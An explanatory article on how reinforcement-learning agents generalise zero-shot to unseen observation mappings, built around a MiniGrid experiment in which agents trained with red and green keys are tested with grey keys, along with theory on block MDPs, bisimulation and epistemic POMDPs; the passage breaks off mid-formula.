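# Zero-shot generalisation of reinforcement-learning agents to unseen observation mappings

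## What changes, and what stays the same, when the observation mapping changes?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An agent that has mastered a task in training may later have to perform it where things look different, for example because the lamps are dimmer, the camera is slightly higher, or the keys are grey instead of red. The task stays the same, but there is a new observation mapping, which is the rule that turns the state of the world into the agent's input. Zero-shot generalisation to an unseen observation mapping means performing well under the new rule without further training. Agents often do badly at this. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) trained agents with red and green keys, and the agents trained with a standard learning method scored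 lower when the keys were grey.

### A key, a door and a goal

The usual illustration is a grid-world, a small board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. In Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a task from the MiniGrid library, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. Five of the agent's seven actions are useful in this task: turning left, turning right, stepping forward, picking up an object and toggling an object, which is how it opens the door.

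An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The agent receives a reward only at the end, which is 0 if it fails and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds. With the limit of 250 steps that Sonar and colleagues set, an agent that reaches the goal in 25 steps receives 0.91. The total reward of an episode is its return. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. It is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return.

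The latent state consists of the facts that determine what happens next and what earns reward: the agent's position and direction, the positions of the walls, key, door and goal, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is locked. By default, the agent instead receives a patch of seven by seven squares, with three whole numbers for each square that give the object's type, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The patch can be smaller than the board, so the observation can leave out part of the latent state. It also includes colour, which can take six values, as Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Minigrid & Miniworld*.

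That colour number can matter to the task. In standard MiniGrid, a locked door opens only to a key of the same colour, as *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. A new key colour is therefore purely a change of appearance only if the door changes colour with the key or the designers drop the matching rule. In a room with several keys, colour shows which one fits, so it belongs to the latent state.

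### One task, many mappings

The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set S of latent states and a set A of actions. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function r(s,a) gives the reward. The observation mapping O(o|s) gives the probability of each observation o in state s. The POMDP also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. At every step, the mapping produces an observation o from the current state s, the policy π(a|o) produces an action a, and the dynamics produce the next state. If the policy acts on s directly instead of on observations, the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, here called the latent task M.

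Several of these processes can share everything except O. Each mapping O_d then defines a domain d, with process M_d. The experiments in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) attach many observation functions to one base process. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) does the same for images, using a two-dimensional platform game.

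In the coloured-key experiment, an environment is one arrangement of key, door, goal and obstacles, and a domain is the set of all arrangements with keys of one colour. Moving the door makes a new environment within the same domain, but changing the key colour changes the domain. Sonar and colleagues trained on 48 environments, half with red keys and half with green. Researchers use these terms loosely, and some who study invariance in supervised learning use "environment" to mean what is called a domain here.

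Many benchmarks change layout and appearance together. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, a single random seed determines everything about a level. Agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) catalogued 55 such testbeds and found that 29 changed the observations, but only 10 of those changed nothing else. In the other 19, a poor test score could come from the new appearance or from whatever changed with it.

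The survey literature calls the more general setting a contextual MDP. A context is a parameter, such as a level number or a colour, that stays constant within an episode and may change the starting states, dynamics, reward or observation function. In the domains here, the context changes only the observation function.

### Changes that are a different problem

If the same action has a new effect, the dynamics have changed. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) deals with unseen values of quantities such as gravity and friction, with the reward function unchanged. Besides their coloured-key task, Sonar and colleagues train a simulated robot to open doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, then test it with friction of up to 1.5. A stiffer hinge may require a different grip, but repainting a key doesn't change the best action in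 any latent state.

Generalising to new goals is a different problem, although it is also called "zero-shot". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for agents that receive a new reward function at test time and must act on it immediately, with states, actions and dynamics unchanged. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes "task generalisation", where only the reward changes, from "dynamics generalisation", and has no separate category for a change in the observation mapping alone. An agent with a new goal usually needs some indication of what the goal is, whereas an agent facing grey keys needs no new instruction.

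New actions are outside this problem. Kirk and colleagues assume the same action set throughout, and a network with seven outputs cannot select an eighth action.

### Testing without practice

In a zero-shot test, the policy gets no training in the new domain and no data from it beforehand. Kirk and colleagues still allow adaptation within a single episode, so a policy with memory may work out what the grey object is during its one attempt. Transfer learning and meta-learning typically give the agent several episodes to adjust.

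An experiment by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues shows where the line runs. They trained an agent on a flat grid to go to a named object, then copied parts of its network into an agent that had a similar task in a three-dimensional world, seen from the agent's own position. The observations were entirely new. But the second agent then trained for 200,000 steps, and the researchers measured how fast it learned, so this was transfer learning. (Copying only the part that chooses actions made learning about 9% worse on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points.)

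The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap. Write J(π; M_d) for the expected return of policy π in domain d, and J(π; D) for its average when domains come from a distribution D. Then

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_test).

The training and test domains can come from the same distribution or from different ones. Song and colleagues sample their training domains at random from the distribution on which they evaluate the policy, so their generalisation gap measures how much better the policy performs on the sampled domains than on the whole distribution. Testing on grey keys after training on red and green ones is harder, because the training distribution contained no grey keys.

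A policy can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues want the gap reported alongside test performance and never in its place. Return can also blend different kinds of failure into one number. Under the Door Key formula with 250 steps, an agent that always reaches the goal but takes 150 steps earns 0.46. An agent that reaches it in 22 steps half the time and never reaches it otherwise earns about the same. Their success rates, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, are 100% and 50%. Cherepanov and colleagues report success rate beside return for this sort of reason.

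There is also a choice about what the agent should be good at. Song and colleagues aim at the average return over domains. Sonar and colleagues state a stricter aim, the return in the worst domain:

R_all(π) = min over d of J(π; M_d),

where d runs over all domains of interest, seen and unseen, and each J is itself an average over the environments in that domain. The two aims can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy scores 0.94 with red keys, 0.94 with green and 0.50 with grey, and another scores 0.78 with all three. The first has the better average, 0.79 against 0.78. The second has much the better minimum.

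The average depends on how often each domain occurs, which a designer may not know in advance. The minimum does not depend on these frequencies, but experiments cannot measure it when the set of domains is open-ended. A test with grey keys, for example, shows only that the worst case is no better than the grey result. Sonar and colleagues concede that good performance on all domains may be impossible without some assumption linking the training domains to the rest. One common assumption is that each observation can come from only one latent state, which defines a block MDP.

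### The induced state policy

The policy acts on observations, while reward and dynamics depend on latent states. Cherepanov and colleagues connect the two with what they call the induced state policy:

π_d(a|s) = Σ_o π(a|o) O_d(o|s).

In domain d, the probability of taking an action in a latent state is the policy's probability of that action averaged over the observations d can produce from that state, weighted by how likely each observation is. (For continuous observations, the sum becomes an integral.) The resulting rule for acting on latent states generally differs between domains, even though the network's weights are identical.

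Running π in domain d then produces the same probabilities over sequences of states and actions as running π_d directly in the latent task M. The proof rests on one feature of the set-up. Once the action is known, the next state depends on the old state and the action and on nothing else, so an observation can influence the future only through the action it prompts. It follows that J(π; M_d) = J(π_d; M), and for any two domains d and e

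J(π; M_d) − J(π; M_e) = J(π_d; M) − J(π_e; M).

A purely visual gap equals the difference in return between two policies in the same task. The same is true of gaps in success rate, distance travelled and any other measure that depends only on states and actions.

The following made-up example has two latent states. In state K, the agent faces the key and should pick it up. In state L, it holds the key, faces the locked door and should open it. The right action in K leads to L, the right action in L earns a reward of 1, and any wrong action ends the episode with no reward. The key and door share a colour. In the red domain, both always appear red. In the grey domain, a poor sensor shows them as grey with probability 0.8 and red with probability 0.2, drawn independently at each step. The table gives the probability that the policy takes the right action.

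| Latent state | Input is red | Input is grey | Induced, red domain | Induced, grey domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (pick up key) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67 |
| L (open door) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91 |

The expected return is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 in the red domain and 0.67 × 0.91 = 0.6097 in the grey one, a gap of about 0.29. Summing over the four possible colour sequences in the grey domain also gives 0.6097. If the induced policy handled grey keys as well as red ones, the grey return would be 0.95 × 0.91, or about 0.86, so nearly all of the loss occurs at the key.

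The averaging is valid only because the sensor draws a new colour at every step. If it drew one colour for the whole episode, there would be two domains, and the expected return would be the average of their separate returns: 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.6125. The two expected returns are close in this example, but they apply to different sensors.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove the identity only for policies without memory. If a policy also uses earlier observations, its action probabilities don't depend on the current latent state alone. The identity also doesn't explain why a policy responds differently to grey. But it does show that the effect of a change can't be judged by how large the change looks. A mapping that alters every pixel doesn't affect performance if the action probabilities stay the same, while altering a single number can reduce performance greatly.

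### The kinds of change that researchers study

- Object colour: keys, or the agent's own figure, in a new shade.
- Background: a plain backdrop replaced by noise, photographs or video.
- Lighting: extra lamps, or a brighter or dimmer scene.
- Viewpoint: the camera in a new position.
- Symbol codes: in MiniGrid's numbering red is 0, green is 1 and grey is 5, so a "colour" change is really an unfamiliar integer.
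- Sensor coordinates: the same physical state expressed through a different set of readings.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them on seven kinds of visual change. According to the paper, most earlier work used only two: background colour and background video.

Song and colleagues offer a simple model for many of these changes. An observation combines a part f(s), which is the same function of the latent state in every domain, with a part g_d(s), which varies by domain. For the keys, f covers shape and position, and g covers colour. In their sensor-coordinate experiments, f supplies 100 numbers and g supplies another 1,000, which are scrambled differently in each domain. A policy that responds only to f has the same induced state policy everywhere, so its gap is zero. The model fits a repainted key well but a moved camera less well, because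 moving the camera can shift almost everything in the image and leave no unchanged part for the policy to rely on.

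## What happened when agents trained with red and green keys met grey keys?

The agents' average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.80 when they met grey keys. The coloured-key example comes from this experiment by Sonar and colleagues. The average doesn't show whether the agents failed or were merely slow. The size of the drop may also depend on how the software represents colours.

### A very small world

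MiniGrid began as a tool for graduate students at Mila, an AI institute in Québec. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues say its designers prioritised simplicity and easy modification. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still includes the key-and-door task among its test problems.

The library suits a test of appearance because colour is a separate number in each tile's code (type, colour, state). Farama Foundation warns users that these values are not pixels. A red key is (5, 0, 0), a green key is (5, 1, 0) and a grey key is (5, 5, 0). Sonar and colleagues gave their agents a view of five by five tiles, or 75 integers. Turning a green key grey changes one of these integers, or two if the door also changes colour, which the paper doesn't specify.

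The worlds were also five by five. In MiniGrid's example code the outer ring of tiles is wall, which leaves a three by three interior. If a dividing wall fills the middle column, the agent and the key share a room of three squares. There are six ways to place them, four directions for the agent to face and three positions for the door, which makes 72 layouts if the goal stays in one corner and 216 if it can occupy any square of its column. By this count, the 48 training environments probably included many of the test layouts, so the grey test is close to a test of colour alone.

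### The rewards

The baseline agents trained on the pooled red-key and green-key environments with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This standard algorithm makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected and limits how much one update can change the policy. The other agents used the paper's own method, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), which trains one policy per key colour and averages them.

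Both kinds of agent trained for 120,000 steps and had no memory of earlier observations. Sonar and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and measured the average reward on 50 test environments, where reaching the goal in t steps earned 1 − 0.9t/250.

| Method | Red keys (training) | Green keys (training) | Grey keys (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
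| IPO | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.94 ± 0.003 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation across the ten seeds. The generalisation gap is 0.14 for PPO and 0.09 for IPO.

### Slow agents or stuck agents?

Sonar and colleagues report rewards, not success rates or episode lengths. What follows is calculation from their averages.

The lower rewards with grey keys could reflect slower episodes, failures to reach the goal, or both. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to about 17 steps. If the PPO agents always reached the goal with grey keys, their reward of 0.80 means they took about 56 steps, more than three times as long. If they instead either reached it in the usual 17 steps or never reached it, they succeeded about 85% of the time (0.80 ÷ 0.94). For IPO, the corresponding figures are 42 steps or a 90% success rate.

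Whether an agent gets stuck at a grey key or picks it up depends partly on how its policy turns scores into actions. Suppose an agent without memory always takes the highest-scoring action, and in front of a grey key that action is "toggle", which does nothing to a key. The observation stays the same, so the agent keeps toggling until step 250. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities will eventually pick the key up.

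In this second case, even a very poor policy can produce only a modest loss. An agent facing the key might pick it up with probability 1/40 at each step and otherwise stay where it is. The pickup would then take 40 steps on average instead of one, stretching a 17-step episode to 56 steps. The chance that the agent still hasn't picked up the key after 233 steps is about 0.3%, so its success rate would be close to 100% and its reward close to 0.80. The reward formula penalises delay only lightly, so an agent could score 0.80 while almost completely failing to respond to the key.

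### How firm the differences are

With ten seeds, the standard error of the PPO average on grey keys is 0.12 ÷ √10, or about 0.04. The fall of 0.14 is between three and four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The advantage of IPO over PPO is much less certain. The two methods' averages with grey keys differ by 0.05, which is about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference (√(0.12²/10 + 0.03²/10), or about 0.039). If the methods were equally good on average, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

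The clearer finding is that IPO's results varied less from seed to seed. Its standard deviation on grey keys was a quarter of PPO's. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance with ten seeds per method. But they may well not, since PPO's average is little more than one standard deviation below the reward the agents earned in training, and a few bad runs could account for much of the spread. For example, PPO's average and standard deviation would be the same if five seeds scored 0.92 and five scored 0.68, or if eight scored 0.86 and two scored 0.56.

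The ten PPO networks earned almost the same reward on red and green keys, with a standard deviation of 0.005 or less. On grey keys, the standard deviation was at least 24 times as large. A designer choosing one of the networks to use would therefore have learned almost nothing from their training rewards about which to pick.

The steadier results may not be due to IPO itself. PPO ran with a learning rate of 0.001 and IPO with 0.0005, so the IPO agents changed their weights in smaller steps. Separating the effect of the method from that of the learning rate would require a PPO run at the lower rate. Most of the gap also remained under IPO. A policy that ignored key colour would have scored 0.94 on grey keys, and the IPO agents scored 0.09 lower, a difference of about nine standard errors.

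### Why the researchers chose grey

Sonar and colleagues picked grey because it is the colour "furthest away" from red and green in MiniGrid's numbering. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists green as 1, blue as 2, purple as 3, yellow as 4 and grey as 5. The order is arbitrary, but a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so it processes grey as a value five times as large as green.

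A made-up linear rule shows what can go wrong. Let c be the colour number of the key in front of the agent, and let m be the score for picking it up minus the score of the best alternative:

m = 1 − 0.4c.

The agent picks up the key when m is positive. m is 1 for red keys and 0.6 for green, so the agent acts correctly in every training environment. It also picks up blue keys, for which m is 0.2, but not purple (−0.2), yellow (−0.6) or grey (−1) keys. With grey keys, the agent prefers the wrong action as strongly as it prefers the right one with red keys.

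The training environments don't rule this out, because any weight between −1 and −0.2 gives the right action for red and green but the wrong one for grey. A weight of −0.1 gives the right action for all six colours. Two networks can therefore behave identically in training and differently on grey, which would fit the wide spread across PPO's seeds.

A negative weight could be left over from the network's initial random values, but it could also have been useful in training because of the walls. MiniGrid's walls are grey by default, as *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) notes, and a wall's code is (2, 5, 0). The agents had therefore seen the colour number 5 throughout training on objects they could never pick up. A rule that lowers the pickup score for high colour numbers would help in front of walls, do little harm with red and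 green keys, and fail with grey ones.

This is an inference from the encoding. A real network has several layers, so it can learn to respond to colour differently depending on the type of object. The combination of "key" and "grey" was new in the test, and the training data did not determine how the network would respond to it.

### The same grey key in other codes

Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* also includes a "one-hot" version of MiniGrid's observations, in which each possible value has its own input that is 1 when the value is present and 0 otherwise. A tile then takes 20 inputs: 11 for type, six for colour and three for state. Grey and green have separate inputs, instead of grey being a larger number than green in the same input.

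In ordinary training, the update to a weight on an input is proportional to that input. If no purple object ever appears, the purple input is always 0 and its weights keep their random starting values. The agent first uses those weights when it meets a purple key in the test. In the linear example, where the margin is 1 before colour is counted, an untrained weight of −0.3 would reduce it to 0.7, and the agent would still pick up the key. With larger starting weights or a smaller margin, it might not.

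The grey input is 1 for every wall in view, so training adjusts its weights, but on walls instead of keys. Testing the effect of untrained inputs would require purple, blue or yellow keys.

The library can also draw the scene as an RGB image, with red, green and blue intensities for each pixel. Red is (255, 0, 0), green is (0, 255, 0) and grey is (100, 100, 100). The straight-line distance from grey to either training colour is about 210, whereas red and green are about 361 apart. The table gives the distance from each unseen colour to the nearer training colour, calculated from the Farama Foundation's values.

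| Unseen key colour | Integer code | One-hot code | RGB code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 1.4 | 361 |
| Purple | 2 | 1.4 | 245 |
| Yellow | 3 | 1.4 | 255 |
| Grey | 4 | 1.4 | 210 |

Of the four colours not used in training, grey is the furthest from red and green in the integer code and the closest in RGB. In the one-hot code, all four are equally far away. Distances can't be compared between the two codes and RGB, and they are only a rough guide to what a network will do. But grey was chosen as the hard case entirely because of the integer code, and with images the same test might have been one of the easier ones.

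Separate evidence, from tests using only colours seen in training, suggests that the form of the input matters in worlds of this kind. *BabyAI 1.1* (2020) compares networks that learned from demonstrations in BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid tasks with written instructions. One version took in the raw integers. Another, labelled "bow" for bag of words, looked up a learned vector for each integer, so the size of the number no longer mattered. With 5,000 demonstrations of going to a red ball, the raw-integer network succeeded 91.3% of the time and the bow network 99.3%. In an easier version, where the other objects are all grey, the rates were 99.5% and 99.7%. With 500,000 demonstrations, both networks reached 100% on both tasks. The raw integers seem to have made colours harder to learn when data were scarce.

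### One colour, one code, one key

The grey result is a single point, so it doesn't show whether performance declines steadily from blue to grey, as the linear example would suggest, or drops as soon as the key has any unfamiliar colour. Testing all four unseen colours in both the integer and the one-hot code would help distinguish these possibilities. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar graded design with objects other than keys. The researchers keep the target a blue square and replace one, then two, then all three of the other colours in the scene with colours absent from training.

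The small size of the world also limits the result. Each episode contains one key and one door, so an agent faces only one unfamiliar object, or two if the door also turned grey. Suppose the 85% reading is correct and a longer task has three grey keys in a row, each with an independent 85% chance of success. The agent would complete that task only 61% of the time. If the agents were merely slow, they might earn less reward on a longer task with a generous time limit but still complete it almost as often.

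Later experiments with coloured keys and MiniGrid worlds mostly test something else. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a blue key opens the door for the first twenty episodes and a green key opens it afterwards. The agent sees all the colours correctly throughout but is not told that the rule has changed, so this tests whether it can learn new dynamics. *ASPECT* (2026) describes a method that uses language to carry a policy over to new tasks, and one of its MiniGrid tests turns the walls blue and introduces a new target object. The method succeeded in 8.8 of 10 attempts on average, against 6.2 for a conventional agent with 50,000 steps of extra training. Because the walls and target changed together, the scores cannot show how much of the difficulty came from colour.

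An older experiment, in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018), used a game called Box-World, in which coloured keys open locks of the same colour and most boxes contain another key. Agents were tested on levels that required a key and lock combination that had never been needed to win during training. An agent whose network explicitly compared every object with every other solved 97% of these levels, while one without that component solved 13%. Each colour was familiar, so this wasn't a new observation mapping, but the result shows that a network's design can determine whether it copes with a new use of familiar colours.

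In RGB pixels, a key and its lock have identical values, so a network could match them by similarity alone. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated their attention analysis with a one-hot input in which the pairing of keys and locks was arbitrary. They found that the network still attended from each key to the locks it could open.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most similar later experiment to the grey-key test. The researchers trained PPO agents in small MiniGrid mazes with red, green and blue keys and doors, then tested them with grey ones. The agents did worse than agents trained on grey by 0.911, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. This loss is not directly comparable with the fall from 0.94 to 0.80, because in these mazes the training colour also indicated where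 the door was. When the researchers recoloured every key and door grey before the image reached the network, in both training and testing, the loss was 0.000.

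## When is transfer to an unseen mapping possible at all?

Agents that encountered grey keys kept most of their reward, but no training method can guarantee this for every new mapping. Some mappings produce a familiar observation in the opposite situation, so an action that was right in training becomes wrong. Transfer is therefore possible only if the new mapping is related in some way to those used in training.

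### Two keys with swapped colours

Suppose a room contains a red key and a green key, and the agent may choose only one. One key opens the door and the other is a decoy. In domain A the working key is always red, and in domain B it is always green. The latent state is the side the working key is on.

| Latent state | Picture in domain A | Picture in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Working key on the left | Red left, green right | Green left, red right |
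| Working key on the right | Green left, red right | Red left, green right |

When the red key is on the left, the agent should go left in A and right in B. If a policy picks the red key with probability p, its success rate is p in A and 1 − p in B. The two rates average one half for any p, so the success rate in the worse domain can't exceed one half. An agent that trains only in A will normally learn to pick red every time and then fail every time in B. More training in A can't help, because nothing that happens there depends on which domain comes next.

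Kirk and colleagues compare this kind of limit to the "no free lunch" theorem, since a change that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. With swapped keys, any gain in A comes with an equal loss in B.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version using tasks with opposed best actions. When total reward is at most 1, there are sets of tasks in which every fixed memoryless policy falls short of each task's best policy by at least 0.5 on average. These tasks differ in dynamics and rewards, not in appearance. But the result also applies to swapped keys, because a policy that receives only pictures sees the same picture in both domains, where the same action has different results.

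Memory helps if the agent can try again. If a wrong key returns to its place, a policy with memory can try red first and then green, which takes one attempt in A and two in B. A memoryless policy that always picks red never succeeds in B. One that tosses a coin each time needs two attempts on average in either domain. The attempts all happen within one episode, so this still counts as zero-shot.

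### What a block MDP guarantees

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, exclude swapped keys by assumption. A block MDP has finitely many latent states, each with its own block of observations. A state can produce many pictures, for example under different lighting, but no two states can produce the same picture.

For a family of domains, the researchers extend this requirement across domains. With discrete observations, it says that for any domains d and e,

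if O_d(o|s) > 0 and O_e(o|s′) > 0, then s = s′.

Domains A and B each satisfy the block condition, since the colours show which key works once the domain is fixed, but together they violate the cross-domain condition.

If the condition holds, there is a perfect decoder ψ that maps each observation o to the only latent state that can produce it in any domain. Applying the optimal policy for the latent task, π\*(a|s), to the decoded state gives the policy π\*(a|ψ(o)). The induced state policy is then π\* in every domain, so the return is the best possible everywhere and the generalisation gap is zero. Lyle (2022) also points out in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that, given a correct decoder, a policy that is optimal in the training domains is also optimal in the test domains. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from a similar assumption, that some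 representation exists in which dynamics and rewards are the same in every domain.

Training may still fail to find the decoder. Suppose an agent trains in domain A and then meets a blue key and a yellow key. The blue key works in domain C, and the yellow key works in domain C′. A and C together satisfy the cross-domain condition, as do A and C′, and each pair has a perfect decoder. But the two decoders give different outputs for every picture with blue and yellow keys. Training in A produces the same policy in either case, so if the agent can choose only one key, its success rates in C and C′ again add up to 1.

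The condition is easiest to satisfy when the domains share no observations, because then no observation can have two meanings. But an agent trained in one domain may then learn nothing about the observations in another. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become "arbitrarily difficult" in this case. If ten latent states each produce a different unfamiliar symbol in the test domain, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to match symbols to states, and without further assumptions the training data don't favour any of them.

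### What the old and new observations must share

To make the problem solvable, Zhang and colleagues concentrate on mappings that overlap in a structured way. In their main example, an observation is a list of state variables followed by noise:

o = (s, f_d(η)),

where η is random and f_d varies by domain. The decoder keeps the state variables and drops the rest. An observation in a new domain may be new as a whole, but the part the policy needs is familiar. The noise can also follow its own pattern over time, like a video playing in the background, provided that it doesn't affect the reward.

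This model, like the similar one by Song and colleagues, covers repainting a key whose colour is irrelevant to the task, but not moving the camera.

Lyle reports that, under assumptions of this kind, invariant causal prediction can identify the relevant variables by comparing just two or three training domains. In earlier experiments, standard methods needed many thousands of training environments.

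Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, require more overlap. Any observation the agent can reach in the new task must be reachable in at least one training task. In their navigation example, the new wall colours or lighting must resemble those of some training task. Training on red and green keys and testing on a grey one doesn't meet this requirement if colour is part of the observation.

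Transfer can fail even when every observation in the new task appeared in training. In a counterexample by Agarwal and colleagues, two starting states require different actions to earn a reward of 1. One training task shows these states as R1 and R2, and another shows them as B1 and B2. Because the numbering of latent states is arbitrary, an encoder can group R1 with B1 and R2 with B2, or R1 with B2 and R2 with B1, and fit the data from each task equally well. The new task shows all four observations equally often. With the second grouping, which is wrong, a policy must treat R1 and B2 alike although they need different actions, so it earns the reward only half the time. Further training of the policy can't correct this while the encoder stays fixed.

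The training tasks contain the missing information, because an agent trained with reward in both would learn the right action for all four observations. The encoder fails because nothing forces it to number the states consistently across tasks. To make the numbering consistent, the researchers propose a simulator that can restart one task from an observation that came from another.

They tested this on a simulated combination lock, with training tasks that shared no observations and a new task that mixed observations from all of them. Without restarts, the agents never solved the new task within the episode limit. With restarts, they needed 7,764 episodes on average, compared with 7,336 for agents given the true latent features and 85,000 for agents with no pretraining. All these agents practised in the new task, so the experiment shows the value of a consistent encoder but does not measure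 zero-shot performance.

### When colour matters

A policy can safely ignore colour only if colour makes no difference to the task. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a relation called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. In their example, new wallpaper in a kitchen doesn't change where the dishes are or how dirty they are, so a robot washing dishes can treat the old and new kitchens alike.

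If any key opens any door, a room with a grey key is bisimilar to the same room with a red one, and ignoring colour is the right policy. When the key must match the door, as in standard MiniGrid, a policy that ignores colour often picks the wrong key. In a room with a red door, a red key and a green key, it picks the right one half the time, and with five keys of different colours, one time in five. Recolouring every key and door grey, which removed the loss in the experiment by Hüyük and colleagues, would cause the same failure when the key must match the door.

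A policy can still transfer if it learns a relation between colours instead of the colours themselves. The rule "take the key that matches the door" works for purple and yellow as well as for red and green, provided that under the new mapping the right key still looks the same colour as the door and the other keys don't. If a dim lamp makes red and green both look grey, the rule fails. The block condition fails too, because swapping the two keys changes the latent state but not the observation.

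Training doesn't always show which rule applies. If every training room has one key and a door of the same colour, ignoring colour and matching colours both succeed every time. Their results differ only when a room contains a second key. In the swapped-key room, neither rule helps because the door has no colour to match.

### Why the best policy may have to gather information

Even when every observation identifies its latent state, an agent with limited training may not know how to decode the state from the observation. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes the task partially observed from the agent's point of view. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In training, the robot learns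 to read every training map perfectly, so it comes to rely on maps. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

The formal version treats the unknown task as a hidden part of the state. After training on data D, the agent has a probability P(M|D) for each task M that fits the data. At the start of each test episode, one task is drawn at random according to these probabilities, and it stays fixed and hidden until the episode ends. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). If the agent's probabilities for the tasks before training were correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the test.

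The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory, because each result gives information about the hidden task. Suppose the agent can retry keys, and its training implies an 80% chance that the red key works. The table gives the expected number of attempts.

| Policy | If red works | If green works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 | Never succeeds | Unlimited |
| Coin toss each time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
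| Red with probability 2/3 each time | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Red first, then green | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The probability of 2/3 follows from a formula that Ghosh and colleagues derive for repeated guessing. The best memoryless policy chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, and √0.8 is twice √0.2.

They also ran a similar experiment with pictures of clothing. An agent had up to 20 attempts to name each item and lost a point for every wrong answer. After training on 10,000 pictures with a standard algorithm, it either named a new item correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until its attempts ran out. One modified agent guessed at random after its first mistake, and another ruled out answers that had already been wrong. Both matched the standard agent in training and did better on new pictures.

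Sometimes the best memoryless policy takes an action that is suboptimal in every possible task. In another of the paper's examples, one action earns 1 in task A and −2 in task B, a second earns −2 in A and 1 in B, and a third always earns 0. If the tasks are equally likely, each risky action earns −0.5 on average, so a memoryless policy should always take the safe one. A policy that can observe and remember its rewards could instead try a risky action once to identify the task, then earn 1 at every later step.

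Gathering information helps only if the episode reveals the result of an action and leaves the agent time to use it. If the agent can choose only once and has no other clue, the best it can do is pick the key that is more likely to work. Gathering information also doesn't help if a single policy is best in every possible task, as when colour is irrelevant.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels, penalises disagreement between them and combines them. It beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. This result supports the general argument but does not isolate the effect of new observation mappings, because Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance.

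### How much training would be enough?

A perfect decoder would turn every domain into the same latent task, which an agent could learn in any one of them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, give the example of driving in countries with different traffic signs. A feature map that extracted the meaning of each sign would remove the difficulty, but designers rarely have one in advance.

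Their theorems concern tasks that share states and actions but may differ slightly in dynamics or rewards. They measure the amount of training needed in queries, each of which reveals the result of one action in one state. Each episode has H steps and a total reward of at most 1. If the differences between tasks are much smaller than 1/H, a good policy for one task is good for all of them.

Differences of about 1/H, where H is the episode length, can make the problem intractable, even if each task is easy to solve separately and one policy is optimal from the starting state in every task. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with H or with the number of features that describe a state and action. The proof uses a tree of choices in which small differences in reward hide the shared solution. With two actions and 30 steps, such a tree has about a billion paths.

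The problem becomes tractable if one policy is nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start, and the tasks share deterministic dynamics. The algorithm by Malik and colleagues then samples

n = (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ)

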